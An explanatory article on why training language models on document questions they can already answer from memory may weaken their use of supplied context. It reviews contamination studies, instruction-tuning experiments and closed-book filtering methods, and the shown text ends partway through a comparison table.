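# Separating memorisation from context use in language model training data

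## Memory and context as two sources of an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question using what training has left in its weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) or using text the user supplies with the question. Researchers call the first source *parametric memory* and the second *context*. A lawyer who pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks about clause 14 wants an answer from that contract, not from what clause 14 usually contains in other contracts.

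Developers teach models to use context by training them on samples that pair a document with a question. Many of these documents are public and were probably in the model's earlier training data. If the model can already answer from memory, the sample may train it to recall the answer rather than find it in the document.

### Where the memory comes from

The memory comes mostly from pretraining, the long first stage of training. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product, because they improve its predictions. For example, it can better predict what follows "The capital of Germany is" if its weights somehow encode Berlin.

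The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 8.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, books and other material, some of it recovered from PDF files, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for its largest model. Later training uses far less data. For the Olmo 3 models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Samples that pair a document with a question usually belong to this later stage, so the model has already memorised a great deal by the time it is trained on them.

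A given public document is probably in a model's training data. *FinePDFs* (2025) reports that Hugging Face's data team had "effectively exhausted" the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and then extracted more than 3 trillion tokens from the archive's PDFs. These PDFs are typically reports, government papers and manuals, the same kinds of documents a developer would pick for a reading exercise.

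Outsiders can often say only that a text was probably in a model's training data, because companies decide for themselves what to reveal. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), they usually share little beyond a cutoff date, a token count and the main sources. Open corpora can be searched directly. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index over 46 terabytes of text and checked it for passages from SQuAD, a reading test in which every question comes with a paragraph. They counted a passage as present if at least 80 per cent of its 50-character stretches occurred somewhere in the corpus. By that standard, 40.1 per cent of the passages they sampled were in DCLM-baseline, a large open training corpus. In two web crawls from early 2025 the figures were 2.7 and 33 per cent, so a lot depends on which crawl a developer uses. The search finds only exact matches,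 so it misses reworded copies. A model can also learn about a famous standard from tutorials, forum threads and source code written about it, without seeing the original.

When researchers can't search the training corpus, they sometimes use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among four equally likely ones. Low perplexity is weak evidence that the text, or something much like it, was in the training data. Bland text also has low perplexity even when it is new, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic evaluations in which the scores of seen and unseen texts were difficult to separate.

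### What a training sample contains

A sample has a document, a question and an answer. Another model, the *teacher*, often writes the answer, and the model that trains on it is the *student*. Some samples also have *rubrics*, each a single pass-or-fail criterion. In the reading benchmark CL-bench, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) word every rubric as a yes-or-no question. The AllSpark team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) uses all of these parts. Its 9,625 samples come from 3,515 public documents, including internet standards, court opinions and game rulebooks. Each sample has at least seven rubrics, and the stored answer includes the teacher's written reasoning.

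Developers use such samples in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the student receives the document and the question as input and the teacher's answer as the target. Much as in pretraining, the student assigns a probability to each next token of the target, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answer, and a judge, usually another model, checks it against the rubrics. The reward can be the *pass rate*, which is the share of rubrics the answer satisfies. An answer that passes six out of eight rubrics would then get a reward of 0.75. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with higher rewards more likely.

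Neither procedure checks whether an answer came from memory or from context. The student succeeds if it predicts a target token from its weights alone, or if it satisfies a rubric from memory. Training on a memorised document can therefore fail to teach the student to use context.

### One question, three documents

Suppose a developer wants to ask which port a secure web server listens on. (A port is a number that identifies which program on a computer a message is for.) The developer makes three samples.

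The document in one sample is the specification of HTTPS, the protocol behind secure web pages, and the answer is port 443. For another sample, the developer takes the same specification, renames the protocol Velden throughout, and changes 443 to 6128. Replacing names and numbers with others of the same type is called *entity substitution*. The last document is the manual for an industrial pump, and it has never left the manufacturer's network. The pump's settings page runs on a secure web server that listens on port 7302.

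| Document | Answer with the document | Answer without it | Answer after someone alters the port number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS specification | 443 | 443, from memory | The new number if the model follows the page, 443 if memory wins |
| Renamed standard (Velden) | 6128 | A guess, quite possibly 443 | The new number, unless the model recognises HTTPS and falls back on 443 |
| Private pump manual | 7302 | A guess, or an admission that it cannot tell | The new number |

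In a *closed-book test*, the model is asked the question without the document. For the HTTPS sample, removing the document does not change the answer, and a model that ignored the specification would still get full marks. The altered specification is a *counterfactual document* because it contradicts what the model has memorised. This contradiction is a *knowledge conflict*, and models do not always resolve it the same way. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that models relied on memory more often as the contradicting context grew longer.

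The developer needed to change the number in the Velden document as well as the name, because secure web servers normally listen on port 443. If the developer had changed only the name, a closed-book guess of 443 would have been right. Similarly, if the pump manufacturer had used the conventional port, a model could have guessed the answer even though the manual was secret.

The AllSpark team found a similar real pair in its own data. Without the document, a teacher model scored 100 per cent on a question about RFC 6979, a 2013 technical memo on digital signatures, and 17 per cent on a question about a different standard that the team had rewritten. Because the two questions differ, the pair illustrates the effect of rewriting but cannot be used to measure its size.

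### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a sample "grounded" in its document may mean any of four things, which we will call support, dependence, use and complete use.

*Support* means that the answer is in the document. A person can check this by reading the document, without using a model. All three samples have support.

A sample is *context-dependent* if the model cannot produce the correct answer without the document. The pump sample is context-dependent, but the HTTPS sample is not. Dependence is relative to a particular model, so a sample can be context-dependent for one model but not for a later one. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports how often several models' closed-book answers disagreed with the document. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, Llama2-7B's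 answers disagreed on 54 per cent of questions and those of the larger Mixtral-8x7B on 39 per cent. On questions about news articles, the figures were 82 and 78 per cent. These models are now old, and a current model may well be able to answer unaided a question that they needed the document to answer.

*Use* means that the document caused the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a citation as faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also causally influenced it. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may already have had the answer and looked for something to match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases.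 The reasoning about RFC 6979 contains a visible trace of post-rationalisation, since the words "Check first page" appear only after the teacher has drafted its answer.

The natural way to test whether a model is using a passage is to change the passage and see whether the answer changes to match. If changing the port in the specification from 443 to 6128 also changes the answer to 6128, the model was using the specification, at least on that run. An answer that stays at 443 is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the passage at all, or it may have processed the new number and still answered from memory. The conditions that Wallat and colleagues set for a faithful citation explicitly allow a model to rely on its memory once someone has changed the evidence.

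*Complete use* means that the model used every relevant part of the document. Suppose the pump manual gives the port, 7302, in chapter 2 and an exception for units with two network cards in an appendix. If the question is about a unit with one card, a model that uses only chapter 2 will still answer correctly. It needed and used the document, but it did not check whether the exception applied, and the answer alone does not show this.

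An answer can have some of these properties without the others, in most combinations. A model may copy 443 from the specification even though it could have recalled it, so it uses the context without depending on it. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) reports correct answers to questions whose supplied documents did not contain the answer, so both support and use were missing. Of these properties, a closed-book test measures only dependence.

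### Benchmark contamination and verbatim copying

*Benchmark contamination* is a related, better-known problem in which test items turn up in a model's training data, so that its score overstates its ability. Training samples that can be answered from memory instead harm what the model learns, and they can do so even if none of the tests later used to evaluate it are contaminated.

The two problems also differ in what the model must have seen. In the clearest case of contamination, the model has seen the test question together with its answer. A training sample can fail to teach context use once the model has seen the document, even if the question is new, because the model may be able to answer from memory.

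For the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's overlap filter flagged more than 90 per cent of the examples in three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the training data contained the source text but not the question-answer pairs. They concluded that the model "gains only background information" and could not have memorised the answer to a specific question. This reasoning is fairly reasonable, if a little generous, for defending a test score, but it would not justify a training sample, because background information can include the answer, as the HTTPS specification includes the port number 443.

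Later work names the two sides of this distinction. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, separate raw text contamination, where the model was trained on the original text, from annotation contamination, where it was trained on the labels. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) similarly separates input contamination from input-and-label contamination. Memorised documents are a form of raw text contamination. Some definitions cover both kinds. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, counts any leak of information that signals the correct label of a test example.

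The overlap is largest in reading tests. For these, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions, so their figure of 40.1 per cent for SQuAD refers only to passages. A model that has memorised those passages might pass part of the test without reading them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) therefore advises benchmark builders to check whether a test's source materials, as well as its items, were in common training corpora.

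Verbatim copying is also distinct from answering from memory. Sainz and colleagues adapt an existing definition under which text is *extractable* if the model generates it when prompted with the text immediately before it. A model that recites a page of the HTTPS specification word for word has almost certainly trained on that page. But a model can give the HTTPS port number without being able to recite any of the page, and Sainz and colleagues leave open whether failing to recite a text shows that a model never trained on it. Copying and answering from memory are the same when the answer is itself a string on the page, such as the author and date on the front of RFC 6979.

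### Four approaches and three disputes

Developers have four main ways to make a sample depend on its document. They can discard the samples that a model answers correctly in a closed-book test. They can rewrite the document so that memory gives the wrong answer, as with Velden. They can follow the rewrite with a *gap check*, which keeps a sample only if the answer scores much better with the document than without it. Or they can use documents that no model has seen, like the pump manual.

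Researchers disagree about how much these methods achieve. They dispute what a failed closed-book answer shows, since a model may have memorised a fact and still not produce it when asked. They also disagree about whether a model that needs a document has therefore used it, and whether filtering improves the trained model enough to justify the samples it discards.

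## Why training on questions the model can already answer weakens its use of context

All four approaches assume that a sample the model can answer from memory is bad training data. Such a sample might only take the place of a better one. The stronger claim is that these samples teach a model to rely less on context, even when the context is new to it. Most of the direct evidence for this claim comes from *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025), which studies instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests.

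### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three open models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat) for up to two epochs (passes through the data). Every 50 training steps, they tested the model on knowledge conflicts. They counted a response as following the context if it contained the answer given in the context.

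They used three main test sets:

- **Biographies.** A script swapped names and other details in the biographies of 500 real people, so that in one passage Enrico Fermi is born in Vinci and paints the Mona Lisa. Earlier test sets had relied on software that missed some mentions of the original name, which left the passages incoherent.
- **World facts.** ChatGPT wrote passages about invented events, with 400 questions. In one, an earthquake in 2030 destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The answers sit at varied positions, because in an earlier set they mostly came at the start.
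- **Quotations.** The prompt asks for a famous saying with the wrong ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" followed by "heavy". There is no document here, only an instruction that contradicts memory.

As Llama2-7B trained on TULU, the share of world-facts answers that followed the passage rose early from 40 per cent to almost 90 per cent, then gradually declined. On quotations, the share rose from 40 to 70 per cent before falling. The summary curve for the same model rises from 30 to 60 per cent, then falls to about 35 per cent. The same pattern appeared across all three models and all three datasets.

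Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. One of the four was SQuAD, but its passages mostly match what a model already knows. A developer watching these scores would not have noticed that the model's use of context was getting weaker.

The summary curve ends slightly above where it began, so instruction tuning left at least this model no worse at following context than it was after pretraining. The model did lose most of its early gains, and "weakens" in this literature usually means a fall from that early peak.

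Goyal and colleagues also ruled out some mundane explanations. Context use often peaked well before the end of the first epoch, which is early for ordinary overfitting. Most of their runs used LoRA, which saves compute by training only small add-on matrices, but full fine-tuning of Llama2-7B gave the same result. Adding the instruction "Answer the question based on the input context only" did not prevent the fall in context use either.

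### Which samples cause the fall

To find the cause, the researchers removed different parts of the training data and checked whether the model's reliance on context still fell. These experiments mostly used Llama2-7B and Alpaca.

They first tested whether the model was memorising more facts during fine-tuning, including facts that the tests contradicted. They removed the samples that mention a country or its capital, about 5 per cent of Alpaca, and tested the model on passages that gave countries false capitals, such as Lyon for France. Reliance on context still rose and then fell, so the model had shifted towards memory even for facts that the fine-tuning data did not contain.

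Use of context fell even when every training sample included a context. Many Alpaca samples are plain recall questions, and only about 30 per cent come with an input text, but training on just that 30 per cent did not stop the fall. Training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word, did not stop it either. This is probably the most important result for anyone who builds reading data, because it shows that a dataset can push a model back towards relying on memory even when every question comes with a passage containing the answer.

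The last filter removed the samples whose answers the model could best predict without the context. Goyal and colleagues took the context out of each sample, measured the perplexity of the stored answer, and discarded the 25 per cent of samples with the lowest perplexity. When they trained on the rest, reliance on context this time barely fell with Alpaca and did not fall at all with SQuAD.

It seems unlikely that the model kept relying on context only because it trained on less data, since the context-only version of Alpaca was much smaller and reliance fell anyway. Still, the paper reports no run with a random quarter of the data removed, which would have been a cleaner comparison. Bland answers also have low perplexity, so the filter may have removed some samples that were merely easy, along with those the model had memorised.

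They call the samples that need their context *context-critical* and the others *non-context-critical*. Context-critical samples are close to what we call context-dependent samples, but the test is different. A closed-book test scores an answer the model writes, while the perplexity filter measures how well the model predicts an answer someone else wrote.

The difference matters for long answers. In one of their examples, the question asks for the five top goalscorers from a given country, and the context is only the country's name. The model would fail a closed-book test on this question because only the context identifies the country. But in supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens, so after the first player's name it can infer the country and recall the other four players. Most of the training signal from this sample therefore rewards recall,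 even though the sample is context-dependent.

### Why the rise comes first

If these samples weaken reliance on context, we still need to explain why it rises at all. Goyal and colleagues' explanation depends on which samples have the most influence at each stage of training.

Each training step adjusts the model's weights using the gradient, which gives the direction that reduces prediction error fastest. Samples that the model predicts badly contribute more to the gradient. At the start, the context-critical samples have high error because the model can't answer them from memory. They dominate the gradient, so training increases the model's attention to the context, which is how much the context's tokens contribute to the next prediction. As the model gets better at these samples, their influence on the gradient shrinks.

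The memorised samples now make up a larger share of the remaining error. The shift towards context may have made the model slightly worse at them, if its weights predicted the answer better than the text did. The model can reduce this error by attending more to the subject of the question, such as "Thailand" in a question about Thailand's capital, which triggers recall. As its attention moves back to the subject, the model relies less on context, including on questions where the context and memory disagree.

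Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a very small model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens: a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". For one training sample, their result says that the push towards the context is proportional to

$$a_c \, a_s \, (1-p)\,(v_c - v_s)$$

Here $a_c$ and $a_s$ are the shares of attention on the context and the subject, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The terms $v_c$ and $v_s$ measure how strongly the context token and the subject token each point to that answer.

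The sign of the last bracket determines which way attention moves. It is positive for a context-critical sample, where the context points to the answer more strongly than the subject does, so attention moves to the context. In a memorised sample, the subject is the stronger guide and attention moves to the subject instead. The size of the shift depends largely on $(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer. This factor falls from 0.8 when $p$ is 0.2 to 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. The product $a_c a_s$ also shrinks as attention concentrates on one token. A context-critical sample therefore has little further effect once the model has learned to answer it.

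The proof shows that the first training step increases the model's attention to the context and the second reduces it. When the context of a test question contradicts what the model has memorised, the probability of the context's answer rises after the first step and falls after the second.

The proof relies on many assumptions. It assumes that the model starts with equal attention on context and subject, that at least as many samples are context-critical as not, and that memory is more than twice as good a guide as the context on the memorised samples. It also assumes that each subject has one answer and appears once, that the tokens' internal representations have a convenient geometry, and that the weights that store facts stay frozen. It covers only two training steps, at a learning rate chosen to make the reversal happen. The proof therefore shows only that the mechanism is possible,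 and the evidence that something like it happens in a real model has to come from the filtering experiments. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context did rise and then fall during training on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this, because in a deep network information from the context spreads into other tokens.

In the same small model, adding plain recall questions, which have no context, increases the pull towards the subject. If the weights that store facts can change, training on a context-critical sample also makes the subject more predictive of that sample's answer, because the model is memorising the sample. Repeated training on a private pump manual could therefore lead the model to answer questions about the manual from memory.

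### Remedies other than filtering

Filtering by perplexity needs a dataset that stores the context separately from the question, and many instruction datasets do not. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other remedies.

One attempted remedy was to add counterfactual samples made by entity substitution. The model's memory gives the wrong answer on these, so attention to the subject increases the error. Adding such samples to Alpaca, equal to 10 per cent of its size, made the model follow the altered biographies, which closely resemble the added samples, much more often. It did no better on quotations. With TULU, where the added samples came to only 1 per cent, the improvement was minimal and reliance on context kept falling.

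The Alpaca model also improved at the expense of its SQuAD accuracy, which dropped from 76 to 62 per cent. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual samples discouraged factually correct answers, and SQuAD's answers are factually correct. This is plausible but a little troubling. Every SQuAD answer is in the passage, so if the new samples had simply taught the model to follow the passage, its score should not have dropped. The model may have learned something cruder, such as avoiding the answer it remembers.

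The other remedy was to train only the "query" and "key" matrices, which control attention, and freeze the rest of the weights so that the model would store fewer new facts. This helped on world facts but not on biographies or quotations, and it could lower standard benchmark scores.

### The chat template and the shortage of context-dependent samples

Wang, Bai and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis with a different test in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (2024; published at NeurIPS 2025). They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it, rather than contradicting the model's memory. They ran it on eight open models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and compared each pretrained model with its official instruction-tuned version.

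Most of the tuned models made more errors than their pretrained versions. But much of this drop in accuracy disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the *chat template*, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. For example, Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1 per cent of the hidden keywords with the template and 95.8 per cent without it. Some tuned models did better than their pretrained versions once the template was gone. So the models could still find things in a text after instruction tuning, but they had learned to give less weight to text marked as coming from the user.

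Attention measurements fit this account. When the template was applied, attention shifted from the user's text to the assistant's own. Wang and colleagues forced some attention back to the user's text in two Llama 2 models. Retrieval improved slightly, but scores fell slightly on DROP, which requires arithmetic on facts from a passage. They acknowledge that attention may not explain the whole bias.

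They suspected that the models learned this bias from samples whose answers hardly depended on what the user had written. To count the samples that did depend on it, they gave each answer $Y$ a dependency score:

$$s(Y)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{h}\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{Att}_h(y,x)$$

For each token $y$ in the answer, we add up each attention head $h$'s attention to all the user's text so far, $X$, and keep the largest sum. The score is the average of these sums over the answer. An answer counted as context-dependent if its score was above 0.6, which means that the head chosen for each token gave, on average, more than 60 per cent of its attention to the user's text.

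By this measure, context-dependent samples made up 10 per cent of the ShareGPT dataset, 18 per cent of UltraChat-200k and 23 per cent of WizardLM-70K. The figures depend a lot on the threshold, with WizardLM's share falling from 34 per cent at 0.5 to 6 per cent at 0.8. The user's text also includes the question itself, so a sample with no document can score highly. Wang and colleagues computed all the scores with one small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, although they point out that dependence varies from model to model. The results suggest that context-dependent samples are fairly rare, but they don't establish a precise share.

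To correct this bias, Wang and colleagues added a special token to the user's text in every context-dependent sample, trained on the full dataset, and then added the token to every test question. SQuAD scores rose in all nine comparisons across three models and three datasets, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. For Llama-3-8B trained on ShareGPT, the score rose from 83.1 to 84.8. The same model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, fell from 7.4 to 7.2, though it rose when the model was trained on WizardLM. The SQuAD gains support the idea that a model can learn separate behaviours for the two kinds of sample. They are weaker evidence that the memorised samples caused the original bias because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the marked samples may also differ from the rest in style.

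### What newer models show

Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral-7B all date from 2023, and developers now train on very different instruction data. Researchers have since retested some of the explanation on newer but still small models.

The rise and fall has not appeared in every study. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on the instruction data of a newer open model, OLMo 2, and tracked it throughout training. Its accuracy on two test sets, including a conflict set from Goyal and colleagues, stayed at around 80 to 90 per cent, with no large fall. The study covers only one small model, but it is the closest thing to a direct repeat, and its result suggests that the fall depends on the data or the model. The model did change in a subtler way during supervised fine-tuning, increasingly following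 contexts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question.

Other studies compare models only before and after instruction tuning, so they can show whether tuned models follow context less than pretrained ones, but not whether context use peaks partway through. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, tested three pairs of pretrained and tuned models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. When the prompt contradicted a known fact in a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", the pretrained models followed it 65 to 87 per cent of the time and the tuned models 22 to 37 per cent. When the same claim came in a short, coherent passage about Messi's basketball career, the gap was much smaller, with the pretrained models following it at least 98 per cent of the time and the tuned models at least 88 per cent.

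This result makes the problem look smaller, because the passages are the better guide to how a model treats a document. Rejecting a bare false sentence is arguably good behaviour anyway. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) also used short false statements and found that tuned models generally followed them no more often than pretrained models did, though the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 per cent more. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares several model families, likewise reports that tuning reduces the influence of context on factual answers without removing it.

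Better evidence supports the claim that the make-up of the training data matters. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three models, one on samples with supporting passages and one on samples without. On questions whose passages contradicted memory, training with passages raised accuracy from 60.7 to 72.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.2 to 71.0 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. The versions trained with passages did worse when they had to answer from memory, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports similar drawbacks for Qwen3 models.

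Lee and colleagues describe their original training passages as agreeing with what the models already knew, so training on passages the models could partly recall still worked better than training without passages. This suggests that a memorised document is often better than none. It does not contradict the mechanism, because they compared finished models and would not have seen a peak earlier in training. Neither they nor Wangsajaya and colleagues repeated the perplexity filter, so the key causal evidence still comes from Llama2-7B alone.

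*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), a newer study of counterfactual training, reports that supervised fine-tuning on conflicts improved context-following by only 4.4 percentage points over a matched control. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, improved it by 36 to 60 points across five models. Those large gains were on test questions like the training data, so they don't show whether the method solves the transfer problem that the quotations test exposed.

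Reinforcement learning may work differently again, because the model learns from its own attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained tiny models from scratch on puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working. Reinforcement learning moved the models towards the better choice. After two failures, when switching tools was better, it raised the weight on the other tool from 56 to 77 per cent. After one failure, when persisting was still better, it lowered that weight from 22 to 10 per cent. But where the pretraining data showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it on the standard training budget, and the switch became even rarer.

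Their algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing from that problem if all of them succeed. If document questions work the same way, a question that the model always answers correctly from memory would have no effect on the model. The harmful questions would be those whose answers it recalls only some of the time, since a correct answer from memory would earn the same reward as one from careful reading.

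## The case for discarding samples that can be answered without the document

The simplest way to get rid of memorised samples is to give a model a closed-book test and discard the questions it answers correctly. Of the three samples about port numbers, this filter would probably remove the HTTPS question and keep the other two.

Testing whether a model can answer without the document takes little compute, because the document is usually by far the longest part of a sample. In *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long case files, GPT-5.1 used an average of 862 tokens on a question without the file and 64,649 with it, about 75 times as many.

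The filter also leaves real documents intact, whereas altering a figure in an annual report may mean that the totals no longer add up. A closed-book filter removes questions rather than documents, so a developer can keep a famous document and ask something else about it. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a report from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab on training a model to reason over long texts, gives a good example in a question about the accounts of CECONY, a New York utility. The model must find the difference between the electricity segment's operating expenses in 2013 and the gas segment's in 2014. The accounts are public and a model may well have trained on them, but it is unlikely to have memorised the answer, 5,129 million dollars.

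Developers can run the test on the model they intend to train, which matters because one model may need the document to answer a question that another can answer without it. Finding a document in a training corpus is much weaker evidence of what a particular model remembers of it.

The developer also does not need to know how the model reached its answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents (models that answer questions by searching the web), notes that a correct closed-book answer does not prove memorisation but cannot have come from retrieval. That is enough for a training filter, because the model could have earned its reward without reading anything. Such questions are common. On BrowseComp, a test meant to require long web searches, six recent models correctly answered between 20.4 and 44.5 per cent of the questions within four attempts without search tools.

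### Question-only baselines

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained reading models on five datasets after scrambling either the questions or the passages. On some datasets, the models barely needed the passages. The Children's Book Test gives a model 20 sentences from a story and asks for a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, a model trained without usable passages got 55.7 per cent right, while the same kind of model with the passages got 52.5 per cent. The passages mattered far more on SQuAD, where a model got 0.6 per cent of answers exactly right from the question alone and 70.7 per cent from the full input.

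The SQuAD result does not carry over to a modern language model. Kaushik and Lipton's models learned from the datasets themselves, so the experiment exposed patterns in the data rather than facts remembered from pretraining. Their question-only SQuAD model also had to pick its answer out of a mix of candidate answers and random words, whereas a model that has memorised Wikipedia can write the answer directly.

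Their method catches answer patterns that most current filters miss. If the right option in a dataset is usually the longest one, a model can learn this only by training on the dataset. A closed-book test before training would therefore keep these samples, and the student could then learn to pick the longest option instead of reading the document.

### Which model answers

The obvious model for checking whether a sample can be answered without the document is the one the developer is about to train. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a full training recipe for an open model, does this for its search agent by having the model try every question eight times with its tools switched off.

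Other teams filter questions with a stand-in for the model they train. *MemAgent* (2025) trains models to read a long text in chunks while keeping notes. Its questions come from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The team trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, but used two 7-billion-parameter models to filter out questions that could be answered without the text. The 14-billion-parameter model may therefore have been able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

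The choice of model can greatly change how many samples are discarded. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that, without retrieval, DeepSeek answered 36.65 per cent of 3,869 benchmark questions exactly right and Qwen3-32B 18.58 per cent. In *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack*, Wang (2025) started with 1,582 questions and kept those that a model got right with the supporting documents and wrong without them. This left 594 questions for GPT-4o, 886 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-1M, and only 129 that met the rule for every model tested. Some of these losses are unrelated to memorisation, because the rule also drops questions that the model fails to answer from the documents.

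If the filter model can answer more questions from memory than the student, it will discard some that the student would have had to read the document to answer, and if it can answer fewer, it will keep some that the student can recall. Losing some useful questions seems better than keeping ones the student can recall if questions are easy to generate, as they now usually are.

### Guessing, abstaining and repeated attempts

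A closed-book prompt can tell the model to guess or allow it to abstain. Moharir and colleagues ask the model to abstain unless it can determine the answer with confidence, and they deduct 0.2 points for a wrong choice on a single-answer question. In its gap check, the AllSpark team instead tells the model to answer from memory as best it can. A model that may abstain can decline questions whose answers it partly remembers, so those questions pass the filter. This is a drawback when filtering training data, because the student model can still use those partial memories during training.

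Forced guessing has its own cost, which depends on the type of question and the number of attempts. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right on each independent attempt, its chance of being right at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the model recalls a fact one time in five, making eight attempts instead of one raises the chance of catching it from 20 to 83 per cent. But on a multiple-choice question with six options, eight blind guesses would include the right answer 77 per cent of the time, so the filter would discard most of the questions that the model knew nothing about.

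Repeated attempts therefore suit questions with open-ended answers, where lucky guesses are rare. Most search-agent questions are like this. Even then, repeated attempts can miss facts the model has memorised. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning recovered some facts that had not appeared in any of 128 earlier samples.

Letting the filter model think before it answers also affects which questions it can answer from memory. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) filters its questions with a reasoning model, Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Thinking), while *PARSER* (2026), which follows MemAgent's data recipe, uses Qwen3.5-9B with thinking turned off. A HotpotQA question needs two facts, and a model that can write out the first before recalling the second is more likely to answer from memory. If the student will be allowed to think during training, the filter model probably should be too.

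### Scoring and thresholds

One HotpotQA question in *MemAgent* asks which "New York city" is home to the director of the film *Big Stone Gap*. The stored answer is "Greenwich Village, New York City".

*MemAgent* and *PARSER* count a response as correct only if it contains the full stored answer. If the stored answer is "Greenwich Village, New York City", a model that replies "Greenwich Village" has memorised the fact, but the question stays in the training set. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a looser rule to clean its test sets. It excludes a question if any closed-book response has a word-level F1 score above 0.5, where F1 combines the share of the response's words that are in the stored answer with the share of the stored answer's words that are in the response. "Greenwich Village" scores 0.57, so this rule excludes the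 question. However, "New York City" scores 0.75, and a model could get that from the wording of the question without having memorised who directed the film.

Using a second model to judge the answers can avoid both errors, though it takes extra computation. In *DeepVoyager-VL* (2026), which trains agents to search with images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answers each question three times without tools, and another model compares each response with the reference answer. Long answers need a judge anyway, because there is no short string to look for.

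The threshold is the number of correct responses needed to remove a question. *Rufus-Air* and *Harnessing Uncertainty* remove a question after one correct response. *MemAgent* requires a "100 % Best-Of-2 score", which is the better of two attempts, so one fully correct response from either filter model is also enough. *Traverse* (2026), another search-agent paper, removes only questions that models can "reliably" solve without retrieval.

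Discarding only the questions that a model reliably answers from memory looks like the wrong threshold for reinforcement learning, because it keeps the questions whose answers the model recalls only occasionally, and these are the most likely to do harm. *Rufus-Air* justifies its strict rule by arguing that training on questions the model can answer from memory "rewards toolfree shortcuts rather than research behavior".

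### Filters in recent training data

Several teams now use such a filter, mostly for search agents, where the retrieved pages take the place of the document. Besides the work already described, the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first filtering round that removes questions answerable without tools, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the same rule under the heading "Memorization". The table compares the filters described in the most detail, along with those of QwenLong-L1.5 and RECON.

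| Source | Purpose | Who answers without the document | What discards a question | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MemAgent* | Long-context training | Two Qwen2.5-7B models, two attempts each | One fully correct response | About half of 80,000 removed |
| *Harnessing Uncertainty* | Search-agent training | Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Thinking), five attempts | One correct response | 17,000 in the final set, after a further filter |
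| *QwenLong-L1.5* | Long-context training | Not specified | A correct response | 14,100 of 42,700 left after all filters |
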